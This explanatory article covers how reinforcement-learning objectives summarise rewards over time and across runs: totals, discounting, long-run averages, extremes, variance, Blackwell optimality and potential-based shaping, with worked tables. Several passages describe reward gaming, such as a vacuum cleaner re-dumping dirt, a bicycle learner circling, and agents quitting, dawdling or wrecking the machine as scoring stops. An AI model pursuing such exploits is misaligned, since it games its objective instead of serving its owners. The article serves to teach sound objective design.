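# How an AI objective should summarise quality over time: totals, averages, extremes and spread

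## What has to be decided when a sequence of states is scored

In artificial intelligence, an objective is the rule that ranks a system's possible behaviours from worse to better. A system that acts over time, such as a household robot, a trading program or a language model working through a long task, passes through many states, and almost any behaviour leads to both good and bad ones. Its objective therefore has to compare whole sequences of states. The usual method is to score each moment and then reduce the scores to one number by adding them up, averaging them, taking the best, worst or last, or subtracting a penalty for their spread. These reductions favour different behaviour, and choosing among them is separate from deciding how good each moment is.

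In chapter 2 of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (4th edition, 2021), Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig introduce the performance measure, a function that evaluates any given sequence of environment states. They illustrate the problem of choosing one with a robot vacuum cleaner. They suggest scoring the state of the floor, with one point for each clean square at each time step and perhaps a penalty for electricity and noise. If the score were instead the amount of dirt picked up in an eight-hour shift, the robot could maximise it by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt back out and cleaning again.

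That repair leaves a second difficulty. The measure now amounts to average cleanliness over time, and two machines can reach the same average in different ways: one does mediocre work throughout, and the other works hard but stops for long periods. Russell and Norvig call the choice between them "a deep philosophical question with far-reaching implications" and leave it as an exercise. The third edition's version of the chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, has the same passage with small differences of wording. Both editions go on to ask whether an economy of moderate poverty for everyone is better than one of plenty for some and great poverty for others. The arithmetic looks similar, but that question is about how good things are distributed among people rather than over time.

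In the first edition of their book, Russell and Norvig (1995, *Intelligent Agents*) described the designer's problem as "deciding how and when to evaluate the agent's success". The "when" is easy to overlook. If an owner inspects a floor only at the end of a shift, the cleaner can leave it filthy until the last ten minutes and still get full marks.

### Reward, run, policy, return

A *reward* is a number that measures how good one state or step is. Russell and Norvig say it should depend on the system's surroundings, not on the system's assessment of its own performance, because a system that grades itself could get a perfect score by wrongly rating its performance as perfect. A *run* is one sequence of states from start to end, also called a trajectory or an episode. A *policy* is the rule by which the system chooses its actions. When chance is involved, one policy can lead to many possible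 runs, some more likely than others.

The *return* of a run is the total of its rewards. Designers often shrink the later rewards before adding. They pick a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, count the first reward in full, multiply the second by γ, the third by γ², and so on. For a run of T steps the discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T.

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial, error and reward. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), a paper on tuning and learning reward functions, states the field's usual aim as finding a policy that maximises the expected discounted return.

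### One summary within the run, another across runs

The phrase "expected discounted return" settles two questions at once. The words "discounted return" say how the rewards of one run become one number. The word "expected" says how the scores of all the runs that might happen become one number for the policy. Call the first function the *within-run summary* and write it F(r₁, …, r_T). Call the second the *across-run summary* and write it ρ. The objective for a policy π is then

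J(π) = ρ[F(r₁, …, r_T)],

where ρ acts on the distribution of F over the runs that π can produce. In the default, F is the discounted total and ρ is the expected value. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Reward Aggregation*, call this formulation standard and point to its use in games, autonomous driving and stock trading. The case for a sum has a literature of its own, but nothing in the idea of an objective requires one, and nothing requires an expected value either.

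Russell and Norvig treat the two decisions separately. Their performance measure scores a sequence, and they leave its form open. Their definition of a rational agent then fixes ρ by saying that the agent should choose the action *expected* to maximise the measure. Most research that departs from the default also leaves F open and keeps the expectation. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) replaces the expected sum with the expected value of an arbitrary function of the rewards. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists the expected value of a function of the trajectory as one class of objective among several. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) applies the function directly to the sequence of states, with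 the discounted total as one example. This last form is slightly more general, because a function of rewards alone must give the same score to any two runs with the same rewards, even if their states differ.

### Four records and seven summaries

A small worked case shows how much hangs on F. Suppose that four runs produce these rewards, on a scale from 0 to 10:

- A: 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5
- B: 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0, 10, 0
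- C: 7, 7, 7, and then the run ends
- D: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 9

A is the mediocre vacuum cleaner, and B is the energetic one that takes long breaks. C does good work and stops early. D starts badly and improves throughout.

| Within-run summary | A | B | C | D | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 40 | 40 | 21 | 40 | A, B, D tie |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 28.5 | 30.0 | 19.0 | 24.8 | B |
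| Mean | 5 | 5 | 7 | 5 | C |
| Minimum | 5 | 0 | 7 | 1 | C |
| Maximum | 5 | 10 | 7 | 9 | B |
| Final reward | 5 | 0 | 7 | 9 | D |
| Within-run variance (lower is steadier) | 0 | 25 | 0 | 7.5 | A, C tie |

The rewards in the table are the same under every summary, yet B, C and D each come first under at least one, and A ties for first under two. C comes last by total but first by mean, and B has the best maximum but the worst minimum.

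The discounted total breaks the tie between A, B and D by the order of their rewards, which a designer may not have intended. B beats A because the 10 comes before the 0 in each pair. If the 0 came first, B's discounted total would drop to 27.0, below A's 28.5. Order matters more for D, which would score 32.2 and beat every record in the table if its rewards were reversed to run from 9 down to 1. Of the seven summaries, only the discounted total and the final reward depend on the order of the rewards. The other five give an improving run and a decaying run the same score if both contain the same rewards.

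Which row of the table is suitable depends on the task. Tang and colleagues mention drug discovery, where only the best compound found matters, and tasks without an end, where a designer may care about the average reward. Nägele and colleagues give network routing as a case for the minimum, because the narrowest link on a path limits the traffic it can carry. In *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Ren and Xie (2026) study, among others, an all-success rule, under which a run scores 1 only if every step succeeds. With 5 as the pass mark, A and C would score 1, and B and D would score 0. Ren and Xie also warn that recasting such a criterion as a cumulative reward can change what is being optimised. The table shows this, since under a plain total B and D tie with A and beat C.

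People who train current systems make this choice too, and sometimes report it only in an appendix. *SeekJudge* (2026), a reward framework for training agents that operate computers, gives each run one overall score and a score for every step. It averages the step scores instead of summing them, so that a longer run gets no extra reward for its length. On step scores alone, C would therefore beat A by 7 to 5, whereas a sum would put A ahead by 40 to 21. *SeekJudge* set the weight of the step term at 2 before training and tried no other value.

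The effect shows up in trained behaviour as well as in tables. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation In Reinforcement Learning*, built a grid of 3 rows and 12 columns with gold mines in it. The system starts in the bottom left corner and has 11 moves. Each mine gives its reward once, and a move into a square without a mine loses 1 point. Going straight along the bottom row gives a total of 27.5 and a largest single reward of 6. Going up first and then along the top row gives a total of 26.8 and a largest single reward of 9. The researchers trained one learner to maximise the total and another to maximise the largest single reward, ten times each. The first settled on the bottom row and the second on the top row every time. Early in training, the second learner also tended to cut across squares with a penalty of 8 points, because a loss along the way does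 not lower the maximum.

When the total favours the wrong behaviour, a designer can sometimes fix this by changing the rewards and keeping the total. Nägele and colleagues give a general method for translating another summary into a total, but the translated reward for a step can depend on what happened earlier in the run, so the system has to track extra information. Tang and colleagues argue for leaving the rewards alone, because they often have a meaning within the task (a payment, a distance, a quantity of fuel) and altering them can introduce unwanted trade-offs. Somebody still has to decide which summary matters, such as the minimum, whether that decision is expressed in the rewards or in how they are combined.

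### What the across-run summary adds

The four records are single runs, so ρ has no effect on them. Three policies for an eight-step task show its effect. *Steady* always produces record A, and *Alternating* always produces record B. *Coin* depends on one coin toss at the start, with all eight rewards equal to 10 on heads and 0 on tails.

| Within-run summary | Across-run summary | Steady | Alternating | Coin |
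| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total | Expected value | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | Worst run | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Minimum | Expected value | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Minimum | Worst run | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The default, in the top row, gives all three the same score. Changing only the across-run summary lowers Coin's score and leaves Alternating's equal to Steady's. Changing only the within-run summary lowers Alternating's score instead, and Coin's stays equal to Steady's.

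This matters to anyone who wants a system to be less erratic, because "erratic" can describe both problems. Someone using Alternating has a bad moment at every second step of every run, while someone using Coin has a run that is either all good or all bad, and learns which at the start. If a designer responds to complaints about Alternating with a cautious across-run criterion, such as the mean of the worst tenth of run scores, nothing will change. Variance within a run identifies Alternating as erratic, whereas variance of the return across runs identifies Coin.

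Whether the expected value is a good ρ depends largely on how many times the system will run and who bears the losses. Over thousands of similar runs, Coin's gains and losses mostly cancel, so an owner who cares only about the sum has little reason to mind the losses. If the system runs only once, no other runs can offset a loss, and if its bad runs fall on different people, one person's gain doesn't compensate another who gets tails.

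### Summarise first, average second

Scoring a sequence of uncertain rewards means summarising over time steps and over chance outcomes, and the order of the two summaries matters. Suppose a run has two steps with independent rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 10. Each reward has an expected value of 5, so the larger of the two expected values is 5. But the expected value of the larger reward is 7.5, because at least one reward is 10 in three cases out of four. Similarly, the smaller of the two expected values is 5, but the expected value of the smaller reward is 2.5.

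A total has no such gap. The result is 10 whether we add or average first. This holds even if the rewards depend on each other, and it holds with discounting, which only multiplies each reward by a constant. The mean has no gap either when every run has the same length, but it can have one when lengths vary. For example, if a policy produces record A half the time and record C half the time, its expected mean is 6, while its expected total divided by its expected length is 30.5/5.5, or about 5.5.

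The confusion does no harm with the default, so it is easy to carry over to a summary where it does. The standard way to solve a sequential decision problem is dynamic programming, which works backwards from the values of the states that follow. For a discounted total, the value of a state is the expected sum of the next reward and γ times the value of the next state. The obvious edit for maximising the best reward instead, replacing "the sum of" with "the larger of", wrongly compares a reward with an average, because the value of the next state is already an average over possible futures. The rule should compare the reward with each outcome that might occur.

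An early method made a mistake of this kind. According to Tang and colleagues, Quah and Quek proposed in 2006 to maximise the expected peak reward but swapped the expectation and the maximum, so in effect they maximised the peak of the expected rewards. In the two-step example, their method would have given 5. Gottipati and colleagues later corrected part of this. Their rule gives the correct 7.5 in that example, and the moves in their gold-mine grid were deterministic, so this kind of error could not arise there.

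*To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024) showed that the corrected 2020 rule can still choose the wrong policy when rewards are random. In its example, two policies both collect 6 on the first step. On the second step, the first policy gets 12 or 0 at even odds, and the second gets 9 or 7. The best reward of the run is therefore 12 or 6 under the first policy and 9 or 7 under the second, so the first is better, with an average of 9 against 8. The 2020 rule averages the second-step rewards, giving 6 and 8, before it compares them with the 6 already collected. It therefore scores the policies at 6 and 8 and picks the second. Averaging first lets the possible 0 lower the first policy's score, even though the best reward of the run cannot fall below the 6 already collected. If the first step's reward is ignored, the second policy is better.

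## Total, discounted total or long-run average

Most objectives for systems that act over time add up rewards. The plain total, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, stops at a horizon of T steps. The discounted total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, gives later rewards less weight and can continue indefinitely. Its terms shrink fast enough to keep the sum finite if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded.

The *long-run average* is the limit of the mean reward per step as the run grows without end:

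lim (r₁ + … + r_T) / T, as T → ∞.

In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) explain that researchers adopted the discounted total and the long-run average because the plain total can be infinite over an endless run, and two infinite totals cannot be ranked. Ronald Howard turned to the average in 1960. David Blackwell took up the discounted total in 1962, after earlier work on it by Richard Bellman.

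### A sprint against a steady pace

Suppose a sprint policy earns 10 per step for ten steps and then 0 forever, while a steady policy earns 6 per step forever.

| Summary | Sprint | Steady policy | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total over 12 steps | 100 | 72 | Sprint |
| Total over 16 steps | 100 | 96 | Sprint |
| Total over 17 steps | 100 | 102 | Steady |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.9 | 65.1 | 60 | Sprint |
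| Discounted total, γ = 0.95 | 80.3 | 120 | Steady |
| Discounted total, γ = 0.99 | 95.6 | 600 | Steady |
| Long-run average | 0 | 6 | Steady |

The policy with the highest plain total depends on the horizon, which a designer may have picked for convenience. Nothing that happens after the last counted step affects the score. This matters more if the system can switch policies. Over 30 steps the steady policy earns 180, but 20 steady steps followed by a 10-step sprint earn 220, so the best plan is to wreck the machine just as the counting stops. Under a fixed horizon, the best action generally depends on how much time remains. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball shot from beyond half court, which makes sense only in the final seconds.

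Under discounting, the sprint is worth 10(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) and the steady policy 6/(1 − γ). The two are equal when γ¹⁰ = 0.4, which gives γ ≈ 0.912, and the sprint scores higher at any lower value. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is why people call that number the *effective horizon*. It is 10 steps at γ = 0.9 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99, and the steps within it carry a little under two thirds of the weight in both cases. The weights of later steps shrink quickly, so at γ = 0.9 a loss of 1,000 at the hundredth step lowers the score by about 0.03.

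The long-run average has the opposite defect, since no finite stretch of the run affects it. A policy that loses 1,000 per step for the first million steps and then earns 6 per step forever has a long-run average of 6, the same as the steady policy. If a task ends and earns nothing afterwards, every policy has a long-run average of 0. Dewanto and Gallagher avoid this by treating the task as restarting whenever it finishes, so the average covers many repetitions.

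Sometimes γ reflects facts about the environment. Money earned later may be worth less because of interest or inflation, or something outside the machine's control may stop the machine. If the machine has a 1 − γ chance of being switched off after every step, regardless of what it does, then its expected plain total equals its discounted total. In the example, the machine should sprint if its chance of being switched off is more than about 8.8% per step. If that chance depends on what the machine does, a constant γ doesn't represent it correctly.

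### When a sum fits the goal

All three formulas assume that a run's worth comes from adding up the worth of its steps. The computer scientist Richard Sutton stated this assumption in its broadest form as the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out exactly which goals this covers.

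They treat a goal as a preference between histories, where a history is a finite sequence of observations and actions. The preference also has to rank lotteries, which yield one history or another by chance. Four of their five conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
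- Independence: mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four conditions hold exactly when the ranking of lotteries matches the expected value of some utility function u, which assigns a number to each history. They do not restrict how u depends on time. Any such u can trivially be written as a sum of rewards, where the reward for each step is the change in u at that step. But that reward can depend on everything that happened before, so computing it may require a complete memory of the run.

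The fifth condition, *Temporal γ-Indifference*, rules this out. Let t be a single step, and let t·A mean that t happens first and the lottery A follows. The condition is that each step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, these two lotteries are equally good:

- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

Written in utilities, this comes to

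u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

The theorem of Bowling and colleagues is that a preference satisfies all five conditions if and only if its utility has the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

where h is the rest of the history and the empty history has utility 0. One direction takes a single line: let B be the empty history and call the utility of the step alone r(t). Applying the formula repeatedly gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) and so on. If γ(t) is always 1, this is the plain total. If it is a constant below 1, it is the discounted total.

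For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if its expected sum is at least as high from some step onwards. In the example above, the steady policy is ahead from step 17 onwards. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher long-run average always ends up permanently ahead in expected sum.

The fifth condition allows a step to weaken a preference between two futures but never to reverse it. A designer can test a goal by asking whether anything that has already happened would change which future they want.

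A preference for even quality fails this test. Suppose an owner scores a run by its mean reward minus its within-run variance. As single steps, an 8 beats a 4. After a step worth 4, however, the owner prefers another 4 to an 8, because the run 4, 4 scores 4, while the run 4, 8 has mean 6 and variance 4 and so scores 2. The gap between the two futures was 4 in favour of the 8 and is now 2 in favour of the 4, so γ(t) would have to be −½. The owner is still rational in the usual sense, because the expected value of any score for whole runs satisfies the first four conditions, and only the fifth fails. For the rewards to sum to the run's score, the step worth 8 would need a reward of −2 after a 4 and 0 after another 8.

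Bowling and colleagues discuss a different kind of evenness, from one run to the next. In their example, a run begins with a random reward of 0 or 1, each equally likely, and the system then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. Suppose the goal is to maximise the average return minus three times its variance across runs. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75. Choosing the opposite of the first reward always gives a return of exactly 1, which scores 1, but the system must remember the first reward to do this. They attribute the problem to the fifth condition and say that adding the memory to the state solves it. That seems incomplete, because a penalty on variance across runs also violates independence. A certain return of 1 scores higher than a certain return of 0. But if each is replaced by a half-and-half mix with a return of 0, the mix containing 1 scores 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, while the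 other still scores 0.

A goal with a hard limit, such as "maximise output, provided that the expected safety score is not negative", can break both independence and continuity, as Bowling and colleagues show. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) drops continuity and keeps the rest, which gives a list of rewards in order of priority, where a lower reward counts only when the higher ones tie.

Economists arrived at the discounted sum much earlier. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Tjalling Koopmans with first deriving it from axioms, in 1960, and notes that most work in that tradition assumed outcomes without chance. Pitis starts from seven axioms and derives a discount factor that depends on the state and the action. This factor can exceed 1 for a while, as long as there is discounting in the long run. He argues against a constant discount factor,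 γ, with the example of a walker on a cliff with three endless paths, worth 100, 0 and 50. The walker can jump down from one path to the next but can't climb back. Pitis also assigns values to several routes with jumps. If each path is a single state, no constant γ below 1 reproduces all these values. At γ = 0.9, two of the paths get values of −30 and −20, which ranks them in the wrong order.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, replaced most of these conditions with a single simple one, memorylessness, under which the past never changes which of two futures is better. This condition gives each step a reward and a positive multiplier. A plain sum needs a stronger condition, which they call additivity. Bowling and colleagues later proved that their own fifth condition is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any non-negative number,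 and to additivity if γ(t) is always 1.

### The dispute over discounting

In these theorems γ is part of the goal. It describes how much less someone values a reward that arrives later, so a person who doesn't care when a reward arrives has γ = 1. But researchers often choose γ because learning works better with it. Dewanto and Gallagher call such a discount factor artificial.

The main arguments for an artificial γ are stability and convergence. A common form of dynamic programming starts with a guess at the value of every state and improves it in repeated passes. With discounting, each pass multiplies the largest error by γ or less. An error of 100 falls below 1 within 44 passes at γ = 0.9 and within 459 passes at γ = 0.99. At γ = 1 this guarantee no longer holds, and the basic version of the method may never converge. Discounting also makes estimates less noisy, because they depend on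 fewer future steps, though it biases them. It works regardless of the problem's structure, whereas using a method for the long-run average requires knowing or assuming whether the system can get trapped in separate regions with different averages.

A low γ can even improve the final result. Dewanto and Gallagher cite an argument by Marek Petrik and Bruno Scherrer that, in tasks where most steps give no reward, lowering γ may reduce the errors in the learned values by more than it distorts the goal.

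Critics reply that the distortion is real and hard to control. On a small navigation task, Dewanto and Gallagher found that learners with a γ below about 0.83 settled on worse policies, while those with a higher γ took longer to converge. The error doesn't always shrink as γ rises, so raising γ part of the way isn't a safe compromise. They also note that researchers commonly train a system on the discounted total but report its plain total over a fixed number of steps, which is closer to an average than to the discounted total.

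*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) makes the strongest claim, that in tasks without an end, common learning methods with discounting find different policies for different γ and do not maximise the average reward. An identity in Dewanto and Gallagher's paper gives this some support. For example, if a system earns 10, 0, 10, 0 and so on for ever, its discounted total is 10/(1 − γ²) when counting begins at a 10 and 10γ/(1 − γ²) when it begins at a 0. The system spends half its time in each position, so the average of its discounted totals over time is the mean of these two values, 5/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by 1 − γ gives 5, the long-run average, for every γ.

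In general, if we judge a policy by its discounted value averaged over the states it visits in the long run, the discount factor γ rescales the scores but doesn't change how policies rank. It changes the ranking only when the starting state gets extra weight, which is hard to justify in a task that never ends.

Yin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning*, compare discounting with the plain total, which they regard as the ideal. In data they collected with a discount factor of γ = 0.97, runs with the same discounted total had widely different plain totals. They also bound how far a policy trained on the discounted total can fall short on the plain total. One term in the bound grows with the maximum run length multiplied by 1 − γ, and further training does not reduce it. If the system can loop indefinitely,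 runs have no maximum length, so the bound is infinite.

Their example has two states and an exit. The reward is −1 for moving from the first state to the second, −1 for leaving from the second, and γ for going back from the second to the first. Each loop therefore adds γ − 1, which is negative, so looping for ever has an undiscounted total of minus infinity, while moving to the second state and leaving has a total of −2. Yet from the first state the discounted total is −1 for looping and −1 − γ for leaving, so the endless loop has the higher discounted total however close γ is to 1.

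The example shows only that no single γ is high enough for every set of rewards, because its reward for going back changes whenever γ does. For a fixed set of rewards, a high enough γ does solve this problem. If the reward for going back is fixed at 0.9, the loop has the higher discounted total only while γ is below about 0.966. Above that, leaving has the higher discounted total, which agrees with the plain total. Yin and colleagues prefer to adjust the rewards or the value of the final state instead of γ.

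### Blackwell optimality

Blackwell's 1962 proposal settles part of this argument. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it has the highest discounted total for every γ above some threshold below 1, so the exact γ doesn't matter once it is high enough. Blackwell proved that such a policy always exists when the numbers of states and actions are finite. Richard Smallwood added in 1966 that, under the same conditions, the values of γ from 0 to 1 split into finitely many intervals, each with its own best policy. In the earlier example, the sprint is better when γ is below about 0.912 and the steady policy is better above that, so the steady policy is Blackwell optimal.

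For γ close to 1, the discounted total of a policy is approximately

g/(1 − γ) + b,

where g is the long-run average and b, the *bias*, is a fixed amount that records how much better or worse the policy does before it settles down. The sprint has g = 0 and b = 100, and the steady policy has g = 6 and b = 0. As γ approaches 1, the term with g outgrows everything else. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) puts the same fact as a limit: (1 − γ) times the discounted objective tends to the average reward.

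When two policies have the same average, Blackwell's criterion ranks the one with the higher b first. A late starter that earns 0 for a hundred steps and 6 for ever after has g = 6 and b = −600. Its long-run average equals the steady policy's, but Blackwell's criterion ranks the steady policy higher. The criterion thus corrects the worst fault of the average, which is that it ignores any finite stretch, but only when the averages are tied. A policy that averages 6.01 after a disastrous million steps still ranks above one that averages 6 from the start.

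*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the criterion to language models, to shorten the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. If a correct answer earns 1 and every token (a word or piece of a word) multiplies that reward by γ, then a high enough γ selects the policy with the shortest answers among those with the highest success rate. A lower γ may favour shorter answers at the expense of accuracy. The threshold for γ can be very high. If one policy is right 90% of the time with answers of 1,000 tokens and another is right 88% of the time with answers of 200, the more accurate one scores higher only if γ exceeds about 0.99997.

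In practice, the threshold is hard to find, even for someone who knows the environment's rules completely, and it differs from one environment to the next. Setting γ extremely close to 1 to be safe slows learning. Dewanto and Gallagher note that it can also defeat the purpose, because a computer with limited numerical precision may pick up g but lose the smaller terms that break ties.

Researchers have therefore looked for bounds on the threshold. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) uses ordinary discounted methods, with a discount factor above the threshold, to find policies with the best long-run average. *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality* (2026) extends such bounds to two-player games. Fixing one player's policy leaves a one-player problem, and a γ that is high enough for every such problem is also high enough for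 the game. Even so, *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) mentions a list of open problems in the field that still includes a better understanding of the criterion.

None of this helps when γ describes a real feature of the problem. For example, a machine with a 10% chance of being switched off at each step has a γ of 0.9, and it should sprint even though the steady policy is Blackwell optimal.

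### Working with the average directly

The alternative is to maximise the long-run average without γ, which is now an active subject of research. Jongmin Lee and Ernest Ryu wrote in 2026 about methods for learning to maximise this average when the system can become trapped in separate regions, the case that Dewanto and Gallagher counted in favour of discounting. *Learning Policy from a Single Trajectory in Average-Reward Markov Decision Process* (2026) and *Average-Reward Policy Identification from a Single Continuing Trajectory* (2026) both deal with learning from one unbroken run, which is the only experience a system gets if it can't be reset.

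*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, 2025) explains why methods built for discounting don't carry over directly to long-run averages. A learner improves its policy in small steps and needs to predict the effect of each one. Discounting limits how far those effects can spread. Without it, a small change in the policy can alter how often the system visits every state in the long run, and the usual formulas break down as γ approaches 1. Agnihotri's method, developed with Rahul Jain and Haipeng Luo, bounds the effect by how quickly the starting state stops influencing the system. He reports better results than existing methods on simulated control tasks, with five training runs for each.

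His method can also limit things such as wear or risky contact, but these limits apply to long-run averages too, so they have the same defect. A robot that exceeds its limit a hundredfold for the first million steps and then stays slightly below it for ever satisfies the constraint. Anyone who needs the early steps to be safe has to add a limit that applies to those steps.

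## Runs whose length the system can change

When a system's behaviour affects how long a run lasts, it also affects how many rewards go into the total. For example, a language model determines when its output ends, and a walking robot can end its run by falling over. The total then favours long runs if the reward on every step is positive, and short runs if it is negative.

Suppose a task gives a reward of 10 on completion and a penalty of 1 per step, and takes 15 steps. Doing it scores 10 − 15 = −5, while quitting at once scores 0, so the best policy is to quit. If the penalty reflects a real loss, such as fuel, and quitting loses nothing else, quitting is right because the task isn't worth doing. If the designer added the penalty only to make the system hurry, quitting is a fault.

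Now suppose each step earns 1 instead, with the same bonus of 10 and a limit of 50 steps. A system that finishes at step 5 scores 15. If it finishes at step 50, it scores 60, and even if it never finishes, it scores 50. Discounting removes the incentive to delay only if it is strong enough. Delaying the bonus by a step adds another reward of 1 but multiplies the bonus by the discount factor γ, so waiting raises the score whenever γ is above 10/11, or about 0.91.

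Both examples have the same cause. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the total of a T-step run by c × T. This doesn't affect the ranking of runs that all have the same length, but it can change the ranking if their lengths differ. A total counts every step after the end as 0, so a reward of 0 has to mean "no better or worse than having stopped".

### The mean and good work that continues

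The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to every reward raises the mean of every run by that constant. But it can penalise a system for carrying on with good work. Record C stopped after 7, 7, 7. Five more steps at 6 would have lowered its mean from 7 to 6.375 while raising its total from 21 to 51.

Continuing a run raises the total if the remaining rewards add up to more than 0, but it raises the mean only if they average more than the rewards so far. The same five steps at 6 would raise the mean of a run that began 2, 2, 2 from 2 to 4.5. A system that maximises the mean therefore has more incentive to stop after a good start than after a bad one. This violates Bowling and colleagues' fifth condition, because past rewards change which future is better. Maximising the mean also requires keeping track of more: in Tang and colleagues' method, the program stores both the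 sum of the rewards and the number of steps, and divides the sum by the number of steps at the end.

Programmers often treat a finished run as staying in an end state forever and earning 0 at each step. The extra zeros don't affect a total, but padding record C to eight steps this way would lower its mean from 7 to 2.625 and its minimum from 7 to 0. Tang and colleagues avoid the padding by letting the run end and starting each summary from a value that cannot affect the result, such as 0 for a total and infinity for a minimum.

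### Going round in circles

A system can also prolong a run by returning to the same states again and again. Let Φ(s) be the quality of state s, and suppose that a circuit passes through three states with qualities 2, 5 and 8. If the reward is the quality of each state, every lap adds 15. If the reward is the *change* in quality, a lap earns 3 + 3 − 6 = 0. Over a whole run, the changes telescope:

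[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

In a sum of changes, every quality value between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. The system therefore gains nothing by going in loops, but nothing else that happens along the way affects the total either. A sum of changes suits a goal that concerns only where the run ends up, because a drop in quality that is later reversed leaves the total unchanged.

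The incentive to loop returns if the reward counts improvements but not deteriorations. The vacuum cleaner exploits such a reward by tipping out its dirt and cleaning again. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

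Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the bicycle example to a few states. Each move has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds a bonus of 3 for every move in the right direction, a move forward scores 2 and a move back scores −1, for a total of 1. Without a time limit, the system can always raise its score by adding another such pair of moves, however large the reward at the goal. If the designer also deducts 3 for every move in the wrong direction, the pair totals −2, the same as without any bonus.

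### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a theorem. A bonus like the one for the bicycle is a *shaping reward*, an extra reward that guides a learner towards a goal it would otherwise take a long time to find. They considered shaping rewards of the form

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for a move from state s to state s′. Here Φ, the *potential*, can be any function of the state. Adding F to the original rewards leaves the best policies unchanged. Telescoping explains why. With discounting, the shaping rewards of a run add up to

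γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the ended state has a potential of 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This changes every policy's total from a given start by the same amount, so the full ranking of policies stays the same.

The γ in the formula is necessary. If a designer uses the plain difference Φ(s′) − Φ(s) while discounting at γ = 0.9, raising Φ by 3 and then lowering it by 3 gives a total of 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3, so the system is again rewarded for looping.

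Setting the potential to zero at the end of a run is just as important. If a run can stop in a state with a high potential and the program leaves Φ(s_T) in the sum, the system earns extra reward for stopping there. This is a bug if the designer only wanted to speed up learning, but for an owner who cares about the final state, that term is the whole objective.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from the harmless rescaling familiar from utility theory, any other change to the rewards can make a worse policy score highest, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning, which depends on the choice of Φ. A good potential approximates the reward still to come. In one of their experiments, on a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 and moves succeed 80% of the time, they used minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8,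 which is roughly minus the number of steps left.

Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, later showed that such a learner makes the same updates as one that gets no shaping rewards but starts with Φ added to its initial estimates of each action's value. Potential-based shaping therefore amounts to a first guess, so it doesn't alter the goal and can't repair one that already favours quitting or dawdling.

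### Remedies for quitting and dawdling

The simplest remedy is a fixed horizon, under which every run lasts the same number of steps. Suppose the 15-step task has a horizon of 50 steps and the penalty of 1 per step stops only on completion. Quitting now scores −50 and finishing scores −5. However, the designer has to decide what each step after completion is worth, and the computer spends time on steps in which nothing happens. It also brings back the incentive to wreck the machine just as scoring stops.

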